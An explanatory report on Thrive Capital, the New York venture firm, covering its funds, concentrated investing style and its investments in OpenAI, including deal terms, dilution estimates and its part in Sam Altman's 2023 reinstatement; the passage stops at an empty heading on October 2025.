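# Thrive Capital and its role as OpenAI's lead investor

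## What is Thrive Capital, and how does it invest?

Thrive Capital is a venture capital firm in New York. It raises money from institutions such as university endowments and buys shares in young companies, most of them private. Joshua Kushner founded it around the time he was a student at Harvard Business School, and he still runs it and owns nearly all of it. Its most prominent holding is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Thrive led OpenAI's $6.6 billion sale of new shares in October 2024.

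Sources disagree on when the firm began. Primack (2011), in *New fund for GroupMe VC Thrive*, wrote that Kushner launched it in 2009. Stern (2025), in *The New World*, a long and friendly profile for which Thrive gave unusual access, dates it to 2010, as does Colossus' interview *Building Thrive Capital*. They probably disagree because a small pool of money preceded the first proper fund. Fortune (2014) dated that pool to 2009 and put it at $10 million, whereas Stern puts it at $5 million in 2010. Kushner's parents supplied about $1 million of it, according to Shontell (2023), in *The rise of Joshua Kushner*. In 2011 he raised $40 million from institutions, including $10 million from Princeton's endowment. Primack counted this as the second fund, but most later writers call it the first institutional one.

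Thrive became well known by investing in Instagram in 2012. The photo-sharing company was raising about $50 million at a $500 million valuation, and its co-founder Kevin Systrom offered Thrive $11.5 million of the deal, alongside three of Silicon Valley's best-known firms. That would have taken nearly 30% of Kushner's fund. According to Shontell, Kushner invested $3.5 million from the fund and raised the other $8 million through a special purpose vehicle, which pools outside money for a single investment. Days after he wired the money, Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion, and the stake slightly more than doubled in value. The fund's profit was only about $4 million, but Kushner could tell founders and investors that he had won a place in the most contested deal of the year.

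Later funds grew quickly, from $150 million in 2012 to $400 million in 2014, $3.3 billion for the eighth fund and just over $5 billion for the ninth, in August 2024. The tenth, Thrive X, closed in February 2026 at more than $10 billion. In an announcement quoted by Pulse 2.0, Kushner said $1 billion of it was for early-stage companies and $9 billion was for "growth" investments, meaning larger stakes in established companies.

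Outsiders own very little of the firm itself. In 2023 Kushner sold 3.3% for $175 million to a group that included Robert Iger, then chief executive of Disney, and Henry Kravis, co-founder of the buyout firm KKR. The sale valued the firm at $5.3 billion and left Kushner with the other 96.7%. That valuation covers the management business, not the shares in OpenAI and other companies, which belong to the funds. Shontell calls such sole ownership unusual in venture capital. It allows quick decisions, and she connects it with the departure of several partners who wanted more authority. Kushner lets Thrive's partners argue over each deal and sometimes overrule him.

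How much money Thrive manages depends on whom one asks, and when. The Financial Times put it at almost $25 billion in November 2024, in an article available as Today in the Markets' *Thrive Capital*. Thrive had by then raised only $12.3 billion in its whole history, so much of the total must have been growth in the estimated value of its holdings. In February 2026 unnamed people told Bloomberg, whose article Advisor Perspectives carried, that Thrive X had brought the total to about $50 billion. Two figures then came out in the same week of August 2026, when Kushner sent his first formal letter to investors:

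- $60 billion, the highest of these estimates, in a Chinese summary of the letter, CFi.CN's *库什纳警示硅谷AI投资过热 Thrive坚持集中押注策略* (2026).
- Roughly $25 billion, with no basis given, in The Next Web's *Thrive Capital's first investor letter shows how completely OpenAI has come to define it* (2026). This looks like the 2024 number carried forward.

The best-documented figure is $50.49 billion across 54 private funds. It comes from Form ADV, a disclosure that investment advisers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Equibles' *Thrive Capital Management, LLC* lists it under a roster dated October 1, 2026, though the underlying filing may be some months older. The figure is a gross measure that includes money investors have promised but not yet paid in.

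### The usual venture fund

A venture firm mostly invests other people's money. Its limited partners, typically endowments, foundations and pension funds, commit money to a fund, and the firm draws on it as it finds companies to back. Thrive's limited partners include Princeton and Yale. The managers of a venture fund usually take an annual fee of 2% of the fund, plus 20% of the gain when they sell an investment, which is called carry. FINTRX's *Thrive Capital* lists both charges for Thrive but not the rates. At the customary 2%, a $10 billion fund would pay its managers $200 million a year before it had earned anything, which is one reason investors are wary of firms that keep raising larger funds.

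Most startups fail, so the typical fund spreads its money over dozens of small stakes and relies on a few enormous successes. If a fund divides its money equally among 40 companies and 39 become worthless, the last one has to grow 40-fold just to return what the limited partners paid in. A company worth $10 million can grow that much, but such growth is much harder to imagine for one already worth $50 billion. Most professional doubts about Thrive stem from this problem.

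Thrive buys shares in both funding rounds and tender offers. In a funding round, the company issues new shares and keeps the proceeds. One buyer, the lead investor, negotiates the price and terms and usually commits one of the largest sums. The price implies a valuation for the whole company, either "pre-money" (without the new cash) or "post-money" (with it), which is why press reports on OpenAI's October 2024 round give valuations of both $150 billion and $157 billion.

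In a tender offer, an investor buys existing shares, in this case from employees, who keep the money. The company raises nothing, but letting staff sell stock before a public listing helps it retain them. Investors in a funding round commonly receive preferred shares, whose holders are paid before ordinary shareholders when a company is sold or shuts down. Someone who buys from employees may not get this priority and, as Shontell points out, can be among the last to be paid if the startup collapses.

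### Few companies, repeated purchases

Thrive backs only about a dozen new companies a year, according to Renbarger and Newcomer (2026), in *Big Wins for Two of Venture's Most Envied Firms*. The vast majority of each fund goes to 10 to 15 companies, according to the Financial Times, and about 90% goes to the top 15 investments, according to CFi.CN's summary of the August 2026 letter. Since the ninth and tenth funds closed 18 months apart, a dozen new companies a year would come to about 18 per fund, before counting any older holdings. Many first cheques must therefore be small, and most of the money must go to companies in which Thrive wants a larger stake.

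Kushner says he picks companies for the people who run them. He told Fortune (2024) that technology is ephemeral and that the business is "so driven by the person who's running those businesses." In practice, the firm courts founders for years, lends them staff, and invests again when other investors are nervous.

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, is the clearest early example. In 2015 Thrive put 7% of its $400 million fund into the company at a $2 billion valuation. Soon afterwards, GitHub's chief executive fired three senior executives after a sexual harassment scandal, and Thrive's limited partners started calling to ask whether their money was gone. Thrive sent Nabil Mallick, a new hire from the food company Heinz, to serve, in effect, as interim finance chief. He spent nine months flying to San Francisco and concluded from the accounts that GitHub's growth was speeding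 up. Thrive then bought another $120 million of shares at a 25% discount, raising its stake from about 1% to about 10%.

Microsoft agreed to buy GitHub for $7.5 billion in 2018. Stern, who relies largely on Thrive's own partners for the story, reports that Thrive made about seven times its money. Based on his other figures, the return appears closer to five times, since a 10% stake would have been worth $750 million and Thrive's purchases add up to roughly $150 million. That is still an excellent result, and it depended on Thrive seeing GitHub's accounts while outsiders were relying on headlines.

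When a deal is too large for one fund, Thrive offers the excess to limited partners and other investors through a special purpose vehicle, which lets them put more money into that single company. The California Public Employees' Retirement System, a pension fund, has joined Thrive in such vehicles. In 2021, Thrive registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which allowed it to hold listed stocks as well.

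Competitors are skeptical. One Silicon Valley investor told the Financial Times that Thrive trades in stocks while his firm invests in companies, and that nobody can sell a private holding once its price starts to fall. The managing partner of another New York firm considered whether the math of a $10 million stake could work at 100 times the size: "Is that possible? Yes. Is it reasonable? No." Vince Hankes, the Thrive partner who led the OpenAI investment, replies that people who diversify do so because they lack knowledge, and that the largest companies have grown far larger than anyone planned for a decade ago.

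I think Hankes's second point carries more weight than his first.

A tenfold gain on a company already valued at $150 billion requires it to reach $1.5 trillion, so the method works only if companies of that size are fairly common. Hankes counted six American companies worth a trillion dollars in late 2024, and Bloomberg counted ten by February 2026. The increase supports his premise, but it does not show that Thrive can pick the next ones.

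Managing large funds also strains a small firm. Thrive had five investment partners, including Kushner, when it closed its $10 billion fund. Andrew Golden, who made Princeton's first investment in Thrive, told the Financial Times that the amount of money Thrive manages per person is both its strength and its weakness; so few people can invest so much by writing very large cheques.

### Stripe in 2023

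Thrive's deal with Stripe, an online payments company, shows all of these habits. Thrive had owned Stripe shares since 2014. By early 2023, technology stocks had fallen sharply and few companies were going public. Stripe had paid early employees partly in stock awards that would soon expire, and Stern puts the tax due on them at $2 billion to $3 billion. Before the awards expired, Stripe had to either list its shares or raise close to $7 billion privately.

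Kushner committed $1 billion to Stripe's round before it had come together and later raised that to $1.8 billion, about $1 billion more than any other firm. The round valued Stripe at $50 billion, roughly half its previous valuation. Stern at one point counts the whole investment as part of Thrive's $3.3 billion eighth fund, which would mean that more than half the fund went into Stripe. But Shontell reports that Kushner's team raised a special purpose vehicle for the deal, so outside investors probably bore a good part of the risk. Thrive's partners also spent weeks persuading other investors to supply the remaining $5 billion or so. Almost any venture firm could have joined, according to Stripe's co-founder John Collison, and several stayed out because they were suspicious of an offer so widely available.

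By September 2025 Stripe's valuation had reached $107 billion, and in February 2026 Bloomberg reported plans for a tender offer at $140 billion or more. At that price, ignoring any dilution from newly issued shares, the $1.8 billion would have become about $5 billion. A 2.8-fold return on a $10 million stake would not impress a venture investor, but on $1.8 billion it is a gain of more than $3 billion. The gain is only on paper because Thrive has not sold the shares.

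### AI companies other than OpenAI

Thrive has applied the same approach to several other AI companies. The evidence for its role varies widely, and press reports often give the size of a funding round but not how much Thrive invested.

- **Databricks** sells software for storing and analysing data and for building AI systems on top of it. In November 2024 a person with knowledge of the deal told the Financial Times that Thrive was buying $1 billion of shares from employees. Thrive declined to comment.
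- **Anysphere** makes Cursor, a program that writes and edits code with AI. Thrive Capital's *In The News*, the firm's list of its press coverage, includes a TechCrunch headline from December 2024 that has Thrive leading a $100 million round at a valuation of $2.6 billion, on the word of unnamed sources. An earlier headline places Thrive in a $60 million round that August, at $400 million.
- **Isomorphic Labs**, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, uses AI to design drugs. Thrive anchored its first outside round, of $600 million, in March 2025. Stern writes that Kushner pressed the idea on Alphabet's leadership.
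- **Physical Intelligence** develops AI that controls robots. Its co-founder Lachy Groom described Thrive to Bloomberg as an investor that "gets married to you," but the article gives no sum.
- **Anduril** makes weapons and other military technology. Renbarger and Newcomer list it among Thrive's major stakes, again without a sum.
- **Scale AI** prepares the labelled data that developers use to train models. The company's own announcement of its 2024 funding round names Thrive among the investors.

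This group now includes SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Thrive invested in SpaceX at a $38 billion valuation, and SpaceX has since merged with xAI, Musk's AI company. Thrive therefore has an indirect interest in a competitor of OpenAI, despite its stated practice of not backing rivals.

Besides buying stakes in companies, the firm has helped to start more than 20, including the health insurer Oscar, which Kushner co-founded. *Thrive Capital Finds its Lane as a New Kind of Venture Investor* (Renbarger, Newcomer and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer businesses alongside the main fund: Thrive Holdings, which buys service companies and introduces AI into them, and Thrive Eternal, which invests in sport and live events.

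### OpenAI as Thrive found it

When Kushner and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed an investment in 2022, OpenAI had a structure that few venture investors would have chosen. A nonprofit's board controlled the business, and the nonprofit's mission of developing safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like reasoning, took legal precedence over profit. Investors put their money into a "capped-profit" subsidiary, which limited their returns to a set multiple of their investment. Under a cap of ten times, for example, an investor who put in $100 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would be entitled to any excess. This structure lasted until October 2025. Microsoft, the main backer, had invested $1 billion in 2019 and held rights to share in revenue and to use OpenAI's technology on preferential terms. The proposed valuation of $29 billion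 was about 580 times OpenAI's annual revenue of roughly $50 million. Stern reports that Thrive was the only investor to submit a term sheet, the document that sets out a proposed price and conditions. According to Stern, Kushner argued to his partners that a company able to create so much value could solve its other problems later, including the nonprofit board and Microsoft's position.

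## How much has Thrive put into OpenAI, and on what terms?

The published figures for Thrive's purchases add up to between $2.1 billion and $2.4 billion: nearly $130 million in early 2023, $1 billion to $1.3 billion in October 2024 and about $1 billion in December 2025. The full total is higher, because Thrive bought shares in at least four other deals without disclosing the amounts. Some of the money came from outside investors through special purpose vehicles, so Thrive's own funds paid only part of the total.

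Thrive was OpenAI's lead investor in 2023 and 2024. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, led the 2025 funding round and co-led the one that closed in March 2026. Thrive was one of many participants in both.

| Date | Deal | Thrive's sum | Valuation | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Funding round or employee sale (accounts differ) | Nearly $130 million | $29 billion or $27 billion | Thrive |
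| Agreed October 2023 | Tender offer | Undisclosed | $86 billion | Thrive |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion funding round | $1 billion to $1.3 billion | $157 billion post-money | Thrive |
| From March 2025 | $40 billion funding round | Undisclosed | $300 billion post-money | SoftBank |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion employee sale | Undisclosed | $500 billion | None named |
| December 2025 | Separate purchase | About $1 billion | $285 billion | Not applicable |
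| March 2026 | $122 billion funding round | Undisclosed | $852 billion post-money | SoftBank and five others |
| November 2026 | Funding round, $15 billion so far | Not known to have joined | $1.25 trillion | UAE investors and Coatue |

### Two purchases in 2023

Shontell describes the first deal as a round that Thrive led at a $29 billion valuation. The Information, a technology news site, wrote that OpenAI's employees sold shares to Thrive and other investors around April 2023, at a $27 billion valuation. Who received the cash matters more than the $2 billion difference, because if employees were the sellers, none of Thrive's first $130 million paid for OpenAI's computers or research. Shontell's account gives some support to the employee sale, since she writes that Altman needed money quickly to stop richer competitors from hiring away his engineers.

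In October 2023 Thrive agreed to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times the earlier valuation. OpenAI's annualized revenue had meanwhile risen from roughly $50 million to $1.3 billion, so the shares were much cheaper relative to revenue, at about 66 times instead of 580. Thrive could follow that growth as it happened because its analysts had built a system that showed Kushner OpenAI's usage and sales.

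The deal was still open when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that November. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that it was back on track once he returned. Thrive has never said how much it bought. Shontell's remark that Kushner had "hundreds of millions of dollars at risk" during the crisis suggests that his commitment to the tender was substantial, but it is too vague to give a specific figure.

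Thrive was buying employee shares, which usually rank behind preferred shares if a company fails. Suppose investors have put $10 billion into a company's preferred shares, with the right to be repaid first, and employees and other ordinary shareholders own the remaining 80%. A tender offer at an $86 billion valuation prices that 80% at about $69 billion. If the company is later sold for $12 billion, the preferred holders take their $10 billion and the ordinary shareholders divide the other $2 billion. Someone who bought in the tender gets back about three cents on the dollar, or nothing if the company sells for $10 billion or less.

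These numbers are invented, and Shontell gives only the general rule, not the exact order of payment at OpenAI. But the example shows why a buyer of employee shares had so much to lose if the company collapsed.

### October 2024: the round Thrive led

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, at a post-money valuation that Fortune (2024) gives as $157 billion. Thrive's contribution varies with the report:

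- $1 billion, a Financial Times figure repeated in Techyes' *OpenAI just raised $6.6 billion to build ever-larger AI models* (2024), a copy of an article from The Verge.
- More than $1 billion, from people familiar with the matter, in Reuters' *OpenAI sees $11.6 billion revenue next year* (2024).
- $1.3 billion, in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in funds at $157-billion valuation* (2024).

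The lower figures may leave out some of the outside money Thrive brought in, though none of the reports gives this explanation. The Financial Times profile carried by Today in the Markets says more than half of the investment came from Thrive's own funds and the rest from its partners. If the investment was $1.3 billion, Thrive's funds supplied at least $650 million. That would be about 13% of the $5 billion fund Thrive closed two months earlier, if all of it came from that fund. The profile says Thrive has also used special purpose vehicles to buy more of OpenAI.

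Even so, Thrive was buying less than 1% of the company. It supplied between 15% and 20% of the round. Microsoft added about $750 million to the $13 billion it had already invested, so Thrive was the largest single influence on the price of this round but far from OpenAI's largest backer.

Its terms were better than in the tender offer. This time Thrive received preferred shares, according to the Financial Times' sources. (The round also came with conditions about OpenAI's legal structure and about investing in its rivals, which bear on control more than on price.)

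The valuation was about 13 times the revenue OpenAI expected for 2025, or 42 times its estimated revenue for 2024. Two of Silicon Valley's best-known venture firms, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, did not take part, but both invested the following year at nearly twice the valuation.

Thrive also received the right, offered to no other investor in the round, to invest another $1 billion in 2025 at the same valuation if OpenAI met a revenue goal. This is a call option, so Thrive could buy at the old price if OpenAI's value rose, or let the option lapse and lose nothing if it fell.

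The next funding round shows roughly what the option was worth. It valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money, about 1.66 times the $157 billion valuation of October 2024. If Thrive had used the option then, it would have bought about $1.66 billion of shares for $1 billion. The revenue condition did not reduce the option's value much, since an investor is less keen to buy shares in a company that misses its goal. OpenAI probably gave Thrive the option in return for its early commitment, which helped OpenAI bring in the other investors.

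### 2025: SoftBank takes the lead

On March 31, 2025, OpenAI announced its next round, a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank at a valuation of $300 billion, including the new money. The first $10 billion consisted of $7.5 billion from SoftBank and $2.5 billion from a group that included Thrive, Microsoft and the investment firms Coatue and Altimeter, according to *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* (Ghaffary, 2025). Thrive's share of that $2.5 billion is unknown.

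The Information first reported that Thrive had used its option in this round and so paid the old, lower price. It later corrected the article after a person close to the fundraising said Thrive still had the option and had invested on the same terms as everyone else. Waiting made sense because the option ran to the end of 2025, so Thrive could decide later with more information. OpenAI also may not have met the revenue goal yet.

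A further $8.3 billion of the $40 billion arrived by August, ahead of schedule. Dragoneer, another investment firm, led that portion with $2.8 billion. Entrepreneur India's *OpenAI Raises USD 8.3 Bn at USD 300 Bn Valuation* lists Thrive among the participants but again gives no amount. Smith (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed* that some early backers were annoyed that OpenAI had pushed them aside to make room for new ones. The record does not show whether Thrive was one of them.

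OpenAI's employees sold another $6.6 billion of stock in October 2025, at a $500 billion valuation. *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025) lists the buyers as Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, the asset manager T. Rowe Price and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, but doesn't name a leader. Claims that Thrive led the sale go back to forecasts. Two months before the deal closed, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in talks for secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025) said that Thrive "could lead" it. OpenAI had allowed staff to sell more than $10 billion of stock, and they sold about two-thirds of that, which Ghaffary's source read as a sign of their confidence in the company.

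### The purchase at $285 billion

In December 2025, two months after the employee sale at $500 billion, Thrive invested roughly $1 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $285 billion. The investment was not reported until February 2026. CNBC's *Thrive Capital invested about $1 billion in OpenAI* (2026) describes it as a preferential deal, separate from the much larger round OpenAI was then finalising. Chernova reports in the Wall Street Journal's *Sources* that Thrive paid about a third of the price other investors were being asked to pay.

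The reason for the discount is not established. The best clue is Chernova's description of the transaction as "akin to a call option", which suggests that Thrive was buying at a price fixed earlier. The October 2024 option fits because it was for $1 billion, only Thrive had it, and it was due to expire at the end of 2025.

The $285 billion valuation does not match the terms of the option, which was supposed to carry the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion. New shares could explain part of the gap, because an option normally fixes the price per share, and the same price per share implies a higher company valuation once more shares exist. The $40 billion round alone would raise $157 billion to about $181 billion. The number of shares would have had to grow by a further 57% to reach $285 billion. OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025, which replaced investors' old claims with ordinary company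 stock, might have had that effect, but no report confirms it. Thrive and OpenAI may also have agreed on a new price during 2025, since $285 billion lies between the pre-money and post-money valuations of SoftBank's round.

The terms were very good for Thrive. The round that closed in March 2026 valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. At that price, Thrive's $1 billion of shares was worth about $2.6 billion within four months. Assuming OpenAI issued new stock for the deal, other shareholders bore the cost, because Thrive received about two and a half times as many shares as $1 billion would have bought in March.

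### The rounds of 2026

On March 31, 2026, OpenAI closed a round with $122 billion of committed capital at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI (2026) calls Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank the anchors of the round, and says SoftBank led it together with Andreessen Horowitz, D. E. Shaw Ventures, MGX, TPG and accounts advised by T. Rowe Price. Thrive appears in an alphabetical list of 19 other institutions.

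OpenAI did not say how much Thrive invested, but the other investments limit how much it could have been. Amazon agreed to put in $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That leaves $12 billion of the $122 billion total, of which individuals investing through banks supplied more than $3 billion. Microsoft, the five other leaders and the 19 institutions therefore invested less than $9 billion together, an average of under $360 million each. Thrive may have invested more than the average, but its investment can have been only a small part of the round.

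Employees also sold about $7 billion of stock at the $852 billion valuation, according to the research firm Sacra. It is unclear whether Thrive bought any of it. By August, Thrive was selling part of its own stake, according to The Next Web, which cited Kushner's letter to investors.

Talks about another round began in September. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion and OpenAI wanted $1.5 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that the two sides were close to $1.25 trillion by late October, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and Coatue in the lead. Dina's sources described the money, up to $30 billion, as a bridge to a public listing.

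OpenAI collected the first $11 billion on November 6. Investors quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) named only SoftBank and MGX as participants. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) says that Bloomberg's sources named no participants and that up to $9 billion more could follow. The total had reached $15 billion by November 12, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). It has not been established whether Thrive took part.

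### What a 43-fold rise is worth to an early shareholder

OpenAI's valuation rose about 43-fold, from $29 billion in early 2023 to $1.25 trillion in November 2026. Thrive's first shares gained less than that. Part of the increase is cash that later investors put in, and the new shares OpenAI issued in return diluted the existing ones, making each a smaller part of the company.

Its size follows from the post-money valuation. If new investors put in $40 billion and the company is then worth $300 billion, they own 40/300 of it, or 13.3%, and everyone else's share shrinks to 86.7% of what it was. The four funding rounds since 2023 give:

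| Round | New money | Valuation including it | Earlier holders keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | 95.8% |
| 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | 86.7% |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 85.7% |
| November 2026 (so far) | $15 billion | $1.25 trillion | 98.8% |

The figures in the last column multiply to about 70%, so a holding from early 2023 would have grown roughly 30-fold (43 × 0.70). Thrive's $130 million bought about 0.45% of OpenAI. These rounds would have diluted that stake to about 0.31%, worth about $3.9 billion at the latest price if Thrive had kept all of it. Employee sales don't affect the calculation because they only transfer existing shares.

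Some of the inputs are uncertain. Amazon will pay $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. Leaving that money out of the March round raises the result to nearly 32-fold. Starting from The Information's $27 billion instead of $29 billion has a similar effect. It is also unclear from the reports whether $1.25 trillion is a post-money figure, as assumed here, but with only $15 billion of new money the difference is small.

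The 30-fold return leaves out two sources of dilution, which matter more and would both lower it. OpenAI has paid its staff partly in equity, and every new grant dilutes the other holders. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private markets, concludes that investors "cannot model dilution" for this reason.

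The October 2025 restructuring redistributed ownership in ways this calculation cannot account for, but it also made a return of this size possible. According to The Information, newer investors such as Thrive could not have made major gains under the earlier capped-profit structure.

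## What influence has Thrive had on who controls OpenAI?

Thrive has no seat on OpenAI's board, and its known purchases amount to a small fraction of the company. Its influence has come from money it was about to pay and from Kushner's closeness to Altman and his senior staff. It had the most influence in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman while Thrive was preparing to buy shares from OpenAI's employees. Thrive campaigned for his return and told OpenAI that his departure would affect the purchase. Microsoft had more power than Thrive in both that crisis and the 2025 restructuring.

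### Why the board dismissed Altman

Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports that four directors signed the document removing Altman on November 16, 2023. They were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Microsoft, Thrive and the other investors learned of the removal only minutes before the public announcement the next day, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*. The investors had no formal way to object, and the nonprofit's bylaws let only a minority of directors hold a financial stake.

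The board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" but gave no examples. Fuller reasons came out in spring 2026, at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty, led to the firing, rather than any single act, according to Robertson and Lopatto in The Verge. McCauley testified about resistance to oversight, lies and "repeated crisis events", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Both women had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

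Some of the complaints came from Altman's executives. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, reportedly passed messages and screenshots to Sutskever, who gave the board a 52-page memo. But employees and investors knew almost none of this in November 2023, and many chose a side without hearing the board's case.

### Kushner's campaign for his return

Kushner came out of a meeting that Friday to find a missed call from Altman. "We just immediately went to war," he said in a 2026 New Yorker article excerpted on Readwise. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, phoned Kushner within an hour of hearing the news. Lightcap told Shontell that Kushner asked how he and the company were and offered help, but did not mention Thrive's investment. Lightcap and Kushner spoke around the clock for the next five days.

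The Wall Street Journal reported that weekend that Microsoft and Thrive were "helping orchestrate" the effort to reinstate Altman. According to Unique Tokens' *OpenAI staff and investors swing behind Altman returning as CEO*, apparently a copy of a Financial Times report, Thrive and another investor, Sequoia Capital, were in touch with Microsoft and Altman about their options, including removing the board.

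A year later, several people with knowledge of the events told the Financial Times, in the profile carried by Today in the Markets, that Kushner had been "instrumental" in Altman's return. He had advised OpenAI's remaining senior staff as they tried to understand what had happened and then began rallying their colleagues behind Altman. Kushner almost certainly took part, since he says so himself. The claim that he was "instrumental" is harder to check, because it is a judgement by people whose names and interests are unknown.

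### What the pending tender did

Thrive's strongest leverage was the money it had not yet paid. Gulf News' *OpenAI board pressed by Microsoft, investors to restore Altman* cited people with knowledge of the situation, who said over the weekend that Thrive had not wired the funds for the tender and had made clear to OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect its actions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* reported that by Monday Thrive was going ahead on the assumption that Altman would return, but the deal was in doubt if he did not.

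Neither article quotes a threat, and Thrive declined to comment. Most buyers would reconsider a purchase at an $86 billion valuation after the chief executive, the president and three senior researchers had left. But whatever Thrive intended, employees could conclude that they would probably get their money if Altman returned but might not otherwise. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they expected the deal to collapse or the price to fall.

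Thrive's group planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, according to Heeter and Clark. Split evenly among about 750 employees, that would be $1.3 million each. The actual split would have been very uneven, and other shareholders could sell too, but for many employees a quick sale was worth more than years of salary.

On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. People still dispute how much the tender motivated them to sign. In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for the idea that staff had acted for money. A former employee who had signed called that claim "a blatant lie" in *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, an article from the newsletter Obsolete. "People had millions of dollars on the line, myself included,"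 the former employee wrote, adding that colleagues had repeatedly asked one another how the firing would affect the tender.

The same person also said that many colleagues did not really trust Altman but thought the company would die unless they signed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, said in court that she signed because she feared OpenAI would fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety, according to a trial report on Sarkari Forms. A reader who commented on the Obsolete article said they knew employees who had signed under social pressure, and that the board's refusal to explain itself had also counted against it.

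These motives are hard to separate because employees would have lost their jobs, their shares and their research all at once if the company had collapsed. The tender set a price for the shares and a payment date only weeks away. Without it, employees would have been trying to protect stock they couldn't expect to sell soon.

Microsoft's job offer weakens the tender as an explanation for the employees' threat to leave. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, about 25 times the size of the tender. That would have been enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity (stock they had not yet earned), so an employee who trusted the offer could threaten to leave without giving up most of that pay and equity. It is unclear from GeekWire's account whether Microsoft would also have paid for shares that employees already owned, which are the ones staff can normally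 sell in a tender. Long-serving employees may therefore still have risked losing the money from Thrive.

OpenAI's investors tried to bring Sam Altman back because the company might become worthless if he went to Microsoft (Beltran, 2023). Two people told Fortune (2023) that some venture firms considered suing the board, though it was unclear what they would allege.

### Microsoft's part in the outcome

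Pressure from investors failed at first. On Sunday the board turned Altman down and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that he would hire Altman. The employees' letter followed, and Sutskever changed sides and signed it. Altman was back by late Tuesday.

This order of events suggests that the threat of a mass departure moved the board more than the investors' appeals did. Murati's reply when Altman asked her whether to send the letter is some evidence against this. She said the directors "don't care if everyone quits". But by early Monday she was telling Microsoft that the board was close to resigning because of Sutskever's signature.

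Microsoft could make the threat credible because it, unlike Thrive, could employ everyone. Venture investors might have financed a new company under Altman, as Beltran noted, but not if he stayed at Microsoft. Thrive was OpenAI's second-largest outside investor at the time, but it had invested only about $130 million, compared with about $13 billion from Microsoft.

The evidence for Microsoft's influence is also much better. Text messages from the trial show Altman asking Nadella and other Microsoft executives about possible directors. GeekWire reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Altman then proposed a board of D'Angelo, the former software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. Nadella testified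 that he had objected to Greene because of her ties to a competitor, that Altman had started the discussion, and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions.

GeekWire's accounts of these messages do not mention Thrive. This is only weak evidence that Thrive stayed out of the choice, because Musk's lawyers, who were suing Microsoft, selected the exhibits. Gulf News had also reported that investors as a group were reviewing candidates, including Taylor. But no public record shows Kushner approving or rejecting a director.

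### The condition in the 2024 round

The Wall Street Journal reported that, in the week of his dismissal, Altman told friends it was ridiculous for major shareholders to have no say in OpenAI's governance. Investors had the same complaint after the crisis, because a board that owed them nothing had suddenly put their money at risk. The terms of the October 2024 round, which Thrive led, addressed this complaint. Investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years, Axios reported in a story relayed by Techyes.

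The round raised $6.6 billion and OpenAI expected about $3.7 billion of revenue that year, so a full refund would have cost it nearly two years' sales. The risk of a refund gave OpenAI a strong reason to finish the restructuring and let it tell regulators that blocking the plan would endanger its finances.

As lead investor, Thrive presumably agreed to this condition and may have proposed it, though no report establishes who did. OpenAI was already considering restructuring before the round closed, so the condition may have committed it to something it wanted to do anyway.

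SoftBank's later investment set a tighter deadline. SoftBank could withhold or reclaim $10 billion of its $30 billion if the restructuring did not go ahead, and the financing depended on completion by the end of 2025. Microsoft could veto the conversion. A 2019 agreement gave it approval rights over major decisions, and one of its executives testified that these covered the conversion, even though Microsoft had "zero voting rights". Thrive had less power than Microsoft because it could at most ask for its money back if the conversion failed.

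### What changed in October 2025

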